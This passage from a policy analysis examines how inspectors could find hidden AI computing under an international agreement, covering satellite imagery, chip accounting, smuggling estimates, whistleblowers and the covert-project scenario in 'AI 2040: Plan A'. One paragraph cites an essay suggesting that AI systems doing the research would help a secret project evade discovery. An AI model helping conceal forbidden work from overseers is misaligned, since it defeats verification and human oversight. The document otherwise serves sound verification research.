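
Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study AI computing, argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking it because they reveal little about the number, type or power draw of the chips. FAS replies that images can still support broad estimates of capacity, as at Colossus in Memphis, but agrees that they cannot show the chips. The objection is stronger for a hidden site than for Colossus, which was publicly known to be an AI data centre.

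Outside features offer some clues because AI chips need more power and cooling for a given floor area than ordinary servers, and some of the newest need liquid cooling. But power density varies widely among AI sites. Koopmanschap and Barten's example has 10 MW in 2,000 m², or 5 kW per square metre. Khazna described Ajman as designed for AI, but its announced 100 MW and 100,000 m² give only 1 kW per square metre. A threshold low enough to include Ajman would probably include many ordinary data centres as well.

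*AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization*, a climate study published in November 2026, sorts data centres by such features using decision trees trained on sites with public evidence of AI use. The method does not treat the remaining sites as non-AI, because the absence of a public statement proves little. Sites near the classification boundary count only in part towards the totals. The paper presents the result as a screen for enriching the evidence, not a definite classification. Partial counting works for estimating an industry's emissions, but a treaty inspector has to decide whether a particular building is an AI data centre.

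Inspectors could settle the question by looking for AI chips inside. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends satellite images, especially when combined with inspections of suspect sites. Scher and Thiergart cite figures of about 500 data centres above 10 MW and more than 80% of data-centre power going to uses other than AI. Both figures are old and the AI share has probably risen since, but they suggest that inspectors would need to rule out only a few hundred sites. By comparison, perhaps 100,000 buildings in one country could hold a centrifuge hall.

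An agreement could shorten the list further by requiring governments to declare every data centre above 5 MW, whatever its purpose. Any undeclared building with the same outward signs would then need an explanation. Scher and Thiergart doubt that governments would accept this, because some data centres run classified networks and their owners would not want foreign inspectors inside.

### Many small sites

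A state could also divide the work among smaller sites. Developers already train some models across several data centres, and Scher and Thiergart expect this to become practical over long distances. Instead of one site with 100,000 H100s, a state could run 20 sites with 5,000 each. Each would draw about as much power as 5,500 American homes, which they consider too little to reveal the site. They suggest that even a 30% higher cost would not deter a government set on breaking an agreement.

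Dividing the chips, however, gives searchers more sites to find. If they had a one-in-ten chance of finding each site, and the chances were independent, they would have an 88% chance of finding at least one of the 20. At one in fifty, that falls to 33%. Both figures would probably be lower in practice, because a government would hide all its sites in similar ways, so a search that missed one would tend to miss the others. Finding one site would expose the scheme but leave most of the chips hidden.

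Detection also gets harder over time. Scher and Thiergart cite estimates that each year AI chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt and better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to about a third. Epoch AI's projection for Omaha implies the same rate of improvement in chips. If both trends continued, a training run that needs a 100 MW site today would need a site of about 4 MW two years later, which is smaller than any Clymer's classifier found.

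The most advanced models may continue to need the largest sites, so inspectors could rely on images for longer if an agreement covered only those models. Enforcing a ban on a fixed level of ability would mean looking for smaller and smaller buildings. Scher and Thiergart would therefore put more effort into tracking chips from the factory than into searching for buildings, though they would still monitor data centre construction.

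## Chip records, insiders and intelligence in the search for hidden AI computing

Construction, purchases and people with inside knowledge led searchers to Natanz and Fordow. Construction and cooling equipment are less useful for finding AI data centres that draw under about 10 MW, because these look like many ordinary buildings. Searchers would have to rely more on purchases and insiders. They have an advantage in tracing purchases that nuclear inspectors never had, because a handful of factories make almost all the world's advanced AI chips.

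### Counting chips from the factory

A. Q. Khan's network could supply centrifuges because many workshops can make the parts, but advanced AI chips are much harder to make. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the Taiwanese company TSMC produces almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Three companies make that memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. With so few suppliers, even outsiders can estimate output. Epoch AI publishes quarterly estimates of how much of TSMC's advanced wafer production and packaging each leading chip designer uses.

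Chip accounting compares the number of chips made with the number that inspectors can locate:

$$U = P - D - L$$

Here *P* is the number of chips produced, *D* the number destroyed or worn out, and *L* the number located. The remainder, *U*, is the most that anyone could be hiding. The IAEA balances nuclear material in much the same way, but it has to weigh and sample it, so every measurement has an error. Chips are separate objects with serial numbers, so in principle the count could be exact.

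Koopmanschap and Barten describe an agreement under which inspectors could track each new chip from the factory through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre, and any factory they could not track would have to stop production. They think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips today, because it would be too large and complex. If the tracking worked, inspectors would need to search for hidden chips only once, among those made before the agreement.

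China's own chip industry is the main gap in chip records, because the agreement would have to check the same government that controls the factories. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that this could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei has no access to foreign memory. Even 4% of Nvidia's output would be a lot of computing power to leave uncounted.

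### How large a hidden cluster could be

Koopmanschap and Barten start from Epoch AI's public estimate of who owns the world's AI chips. They give the total as 20.2 million chips, but this matches Epoch AI's other figures only if it is in H100-equivalents.

| Owner | H100-equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that Epoch AI can name | 15.7 million | 78% |
| Chinese customers, as a group | 1.12 million | 6% |
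| Others, partly smaller known companies and partly unknown | 3.36 million | 17% |

The largest owners are easy to name, because Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle hold 71% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that further work could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. They take this as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

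A cluster of a million H100-equivalents could perform 10²⁵ operations in about four hours at a third of its peak speed. It would also draw more than 1,000 MW, about as much as the Portsmouth diffusion plant, which was visible to Landsat from orbit, so it would be hard to hide in one place. A state with that many chips would more likely spread them over ten sites of 100,000 or a hundred sites of 10,000. The figure therefore limits total hidden computing but gives little indication of the size of any one site.

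This limit is also looser than it looks, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates who owns chips, not where they are or who uses them. The sites Epoch AI has mapped hold less than half the world's computing power. A company on the list could move some of its chips into an undeclared building without changing the table. The Chinese row covers a group of buyers and isn't broken down by site, so an American inspector would have to locate all 1.12 million, not just the unexplained remainder.

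Delays between sale and use are another source of error. Nvidia and other vendors record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers, and the chips may not be used until weeks or months later. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If the world's total has grown at the same rate, vendors were delivering about 1.5 million H100-equivalents a month when the total reached 20.2 million. A one-month delay would leave more chips in transit than the million that Koopmanschap and Barten cannot account for.

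The count also goes out of date quickly. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported that Epoch AI's total was just over 15 million in January 2026. If the total grows 2.5 times a year, the 20.2 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025 would become about 50 million a year later. If 5% were still unexplained, that would be 2.5 million.

These are weaknesses of a public estimate pieced together from company accounts, analysts and press reports. Governments could ask manufacturers for shipping records with serial numbers and ask owners to show the chips, which would remove most of the error for chips sold through normal channels.

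### What smuggling shows about chip records

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have been moving them there. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents reached China this way by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total computing power. The 90% interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the upper end, the number smuggled to China alone would exceed Koopmanschap and Barten's limit for the whole world.

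Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. On the export side, it added up nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents from indictments and press investigations, discounted them for false claims, and scaled up the result to account for undetected cases. It assumed that about a quarter of smuggled chips had been detected, partly because investigators catch about a quarter of tax evasion and a third of corporate fraud. On the Chinese side, it multiplied the number of sellers by the volume each was likely to handle. The two methods gave 530,000 and 700,000. The agreement between them provides only limited support for the figure, because each estimate has a range of roughly tenfold and both rely on some of the same reported deals.

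Two cases make up about nine-tenths of the alleged diversion, and both turned on records:

- US prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro diverted $2.5 billion worth of servers with Nvidia chips to a front company. The company could neither store nor use that many, and most of them went on to China. A buyer with no data centre to put its servers in is a good cue.
- Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia counted about 86,000 at its sites. That is chip accounting on a small scale, and it leaves 50,000 to explain. Nobody has proved that they went to China.

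Customs data offer another check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents, more than a quarter of Epoch AI's central estimate. Epoch AI says only that the pattern is consistent with smuggling.

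Its customs-based estimate of where chips end up also supports the broad picture. By that estimate, about 10% of the world's AI computing since 2022 has gone to China, including chips China makes itself. Chinese customers hold about 6% in the ownership table, which leaves out smuggled chips. Adding 660,000 for smuggled chips brings their share to nearly 9%.

Checks by the supplier have failed too. One order for 2,400 H100s was so large that Nvidia sent staff to check whether the buyer had installed them properly, yet Epoch AI lists the order among diversions not known to have failed. Police sometimes act on suspected diversions. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, reports that Singapore arrested three people suspected of diverting servers worth $390 million.

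A treaty with a chip registry should do better than export controls, which start without one. But some of the evidence on smuggling exists only because reselling these chips is legal inside China, so sellers advertise and talk to reporters. A government hiding chips from inspectors would not allow an open market or publish revealing customs data. As with the Khan network, exposing one smuggling intermediary reveals years of earlier deals, but this may come too late to stop them.

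### Insiders, interviews and intercepted messages

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and four colleagues, sets out six "layers" of checks. Three use the chips' security features or devices attached to the chips, mostly to check what known chips are doing. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence agencies, and the search for hidden sites would depend heavily on them.

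Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, including this one, a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues (2025), and Scher and Thiergart's list of mechanisms. Seven of the eight include a registry of chip locations, six include challenge inspections (short-notice visits to a place that another party suspects), and five include protection for whistleblowers. Only two, by Baker's group and by Scher and Thiergart, include signals intelligence (intercepted communications). Both of Scher's proposals also include monitoring where AI researchers work, since a group of specialists who leave for jobs nobody can identify might be working on a secret project.

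| Source | What it could reveal | Nuclear counterpart | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier records | Chips that no known site holds | Khan's deliveries to Libya | Front companies and resale |
| Whistleblowers | A hidden site and its purpose | The defector who described Iraq's programme | Someone must know enough and dare to speak |
| Interviews | Contradictions between accounts | Questions to Iran about the Kalaye workshop | Loyal staff may lie well |
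| Signals intelligence | Orders, plans and messages | Possibly the design of Fordow | Hard to show to third parties |
| Challenge inspections | Whether a named building holds AI chips | Access under the Additional Protocol | Inspectors need an address, and the government must let them in |

Baker's group considers interviews and whistleblower programmes the most ready to use because they need no new technology, but says it is unclear how effective any of the three people-based layers would be. The success of whistleblowing depends on how many people take part in the violation and how loyal they are. The group proposes that staff report privately to the verifiers on narrowly defined subjects, and discusses how to protect those staff from their own government. It also mentions better lie detection for interviews, but warns that governments could abuse it.

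The chance of a leak depends heavily on the number of insiders. Suppose each person who knows about a hidden project has a 0.5% chance a year of telling a foreign government. The chance of at least one leak in a year is then 92% with 500 such people and 22% with 50. Both figures are probably too high, because a government would choose its most loyal staff and watch them closely, and many technicians would not know they were doing anything forbidden.

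*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, an essay on AI companies or governments developing far stronger systems in secret, lists several reasons to expect discovery, such as a huge workforce, heavy energy use, foreign spies and companies' need to raise money publicly. It finds all of them reasonable but none decisive, and suggests that a secret is easier to keep when some of those who share it are AIs. If AI systems did more of the research themselves, a hidden project would need fewer people and so have fewer insiders who could expose it. Insiders have been the most effective source of exposure in nuclear cases.

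Baker's group calls its six layers largely independent, which is doubtful for the layers that rely on people. Whistleblowers, interviewees and recruited spies would all come from the same small set of people, so a government that keeps those people loyal defeats several layers at once.

### The covert project in *AI 2040: Plan A*

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, which writes detailed scenarios of how AI might develop, published *AI 2040: Plan A*. In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, which delays superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) from 2030 to 2040. *Plan A* is a recommendation rather than a forecast, and it had to address whether China could cheat.

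A supplement on covert projects assumes that China competently diverts chips starting a year before the agreement, and that the United States competently carries out the plan's policies. It estimates that China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing (80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median estimate at publication was about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, not accounting for the chance that the project would be found later. Part of the scenario follows a covert project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents, compared with about 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029. About half of the world total is used for AI research, so the covert project has roughly 1/200 of the lawful research capacity.

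The authors expect that gap to keep the project slow because they regard computing power as a main driver of progress. New methods would leak to a covert project more easily than chips would, so the plan lets lawful computing grow and holds back improvements in methods. The authors also expect that by 2040, lie detectors and ways of checking AI work without exposing its contents would make them very confident that no covert project existed. Without those technologies, they still think a covert project would very likely be discovered, but they are less sure.

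Plan A's range of 0.1% to 1.4% looks optimistic beside the smuggling figures. Epoch AI's estimate of 290,000 to 1.6 million smuggled chips is about 1.3% to 7% of the world's total at the time, so Plan A's upper estimate of what China would hide is close to the low end of what smugglers have probably moved already. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Plan A, because smugglers had several years and faced export controls that weren't designed to track individual chips, while Plan A assumes better enforcement and a single year of diversion. But it shows how much Plan A's estimate depends on "competent US execution".

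AI Futures Project acknowledges much of this. In a list of further research for *Plan A*, published the day after the scenario, it writes that it still has "tons of uncertainty" about the best strategy, that team members had different intuitions about covert projects, and that more work could significantly improve the analysis.

Critics have disputed the assumption that a small project must make slow progress. In the online discussion of the scenario, one argued that researchers would probably find and publish a method efficient enough to make AI superhuman on modest hardware, and that Plan A does too little to stop them. Supporters replied that the plan does restrict progress in methods, and one estimated that about 90% of such progress depends on large-scale computing. Another critic calculated that 1.5 million H100-equivalents could match millions of human brains, if a brain needs about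 10¹⁵ operations a second. That would matter only if the covert project had methods that used the hardware as well as a brain uses its own computing capacity.

The researcher Tom Davidson calls large lawful capacity "dry tinder", because a government could quickly turn it to forbidden research if the agreement collapsed. Dismantling the chip industry instead would make a hidden stock of 100,000 processors far more valuable, since nobody else would have much computing power, although its owner could not replace chips as they failed. An agreement that restricts declared computing more tightly therefore needs a better search for hidden computing.

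### Why the search might fail first

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of an AI agreement into three tasks: stopping monitored data centres from breaking the rules, keeping new chips from escaping control, and finding hidden chips. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the amount of computing needed for a violation falls. Inspectors can shut down a data centre they already control, however small it is, and governments can halt production at a known factory, but a small hidden site is hard to distinguish from the many similar sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide above 0.1 MW.

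They do not conclude that research should concentrate on detection, because progress there may be harder than on the other two tasks. Their analysis also leaves out politics, and a government might block chip tracking long before the technical limits of a search mattered.

They and the AI Futures Project reach different conclusions partly because they measure a hidden stock differently. Suppose a state hides 1 million H100-equivalents out of 20 million and never adds to them. World computing grows 2.5-fold a year, and better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, an estimate Scher and Thiergart cite.

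| Years later | Hidden share of world computing | Same ability would have needed, with the original methods |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1 million |
| 1 | 2% | 3 million |
| 2 | 0.8% | 9 million |
| 3 | 0.3% | 27 million |

The hidden project falls further and further behind the lawful ones, as the AI Futures Project expects, but its absolute abilities keep improving, as Koopmanschap and Barten fear. The middle column matters more if the danger is that a rival gets ahead, and the last column matters more if any project that crosses a certain level of ability is dangerous. Holding back better methods, as Plan A proposes, would slow the growth in the last column unless the covert project discovered those methods itself.

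Other people doubt that rivals could observe each other well enough to deter cheating at all. A government weighing whether to cheat compares its gain *g* if nobody notices with its cost *c* if somebody does. Cheating pays on average unless the detection probability *p* satisfies

$$p > \frac{g}{g+c}$$

If a government's loss from being caught would be twice its gain from cheating, a one-in-three chance of detection is enough to deter it. If it believes that secret AI would bring a gain nine times the loss, deterring it takes a 90% chance. In the discussion of Plan A, one participant asked how any agreement would remain stable once both governments had a very efficient method and could each run it in secret. Fear of losing control of the AI could reduce the expected gain, but a government might believe that it alone could manage the risk.

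The doubters have a point on present evidence. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the United States cannot know how China uses its computing power without better information, which could come from a rule requiring sellers to identify their customers. ChinaTalk hopes that the US government has a credible secret estimate. That is plausible, because intelligence agencies knew about Natanz before the public did, but nobody outside the government can check.

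### Where the nuclear comparison holds

Searchers would have less time to find a hidden AI data centre than they had to identify Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow. Intelligence agencies took two to three years after work resumed at Fordow to become confident of its purpose. Khazna first planned to finish its Ajman data centre in about a year and now expects to need more than two. A state could also install chips in an existing building, as North Korea did with centrifuges at Yongbyon in about a year and a half. Once running, a small centrifuge plant needs about a year to make material for one bomb, while 10,000 H100s could finish a run of 10²⁵ operations in two and a half weeks. A state that wanted to keep improving its AI would have to run the site for much longer, allowing more time for leaks.

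A hidden AI data centre would have better civilian cover than a secret enrichment plant. Finding an undeclared centrifuge hall comes close to proving a violation, because there are few innocent reasons to hide one. Data centres are common, and companies use the same chips for advertising, search and recommendations. A hidden AI site in an ordinary business park would not stand out as the Fordow plant did inside its mountain, and its owner would have good commercial reasons to keep it private.

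An AI agreement would also start with a large stock of privately owned chips. Like Iran's missing enriched uranium, chips hidden from that stock would give a secret project a head start. But uranium-235 stays usable in a bomb indefinitely, while chips wear out and newer ones do more work for the same power. An owner who wanted to keep up with newer chips would have to buy again, giving searchers another chance to detect the project.

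Uranium enrichment and AI training can both be split among many small sites, but they leave different traces. Centrifuge plants have to move cylinders of UF6 between them, while AI sites training one model together have to exchange data for as long as the training lasts. Encryption hides the content of that data but not the heavy traffic between buildings, so signals intelligence might notice the connection. The traffic would be harder to notice if developers could cut the amount of data that sites need to exchange, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect training methods that do this to make limits harder to enforce. Each extra site also needs its own building, power supply and staff, which increases the number of people who could talk.

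The comparison with nuclear plants favours AI inspectors most on the supply of equipment. North Korea could equip secret halls because a determined state can make centrifuges, but no state can yet make frontier AI chips in a secret factory. This advantage applies only to chips made after tracking begins, and every quarter of delay adds to the stock that inspectors would have to find. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom's shipments of Google-designed chips alone came to 2 million H100-equivalents, twice the amount that Koopmanschap and Barten could not account for worldwide.
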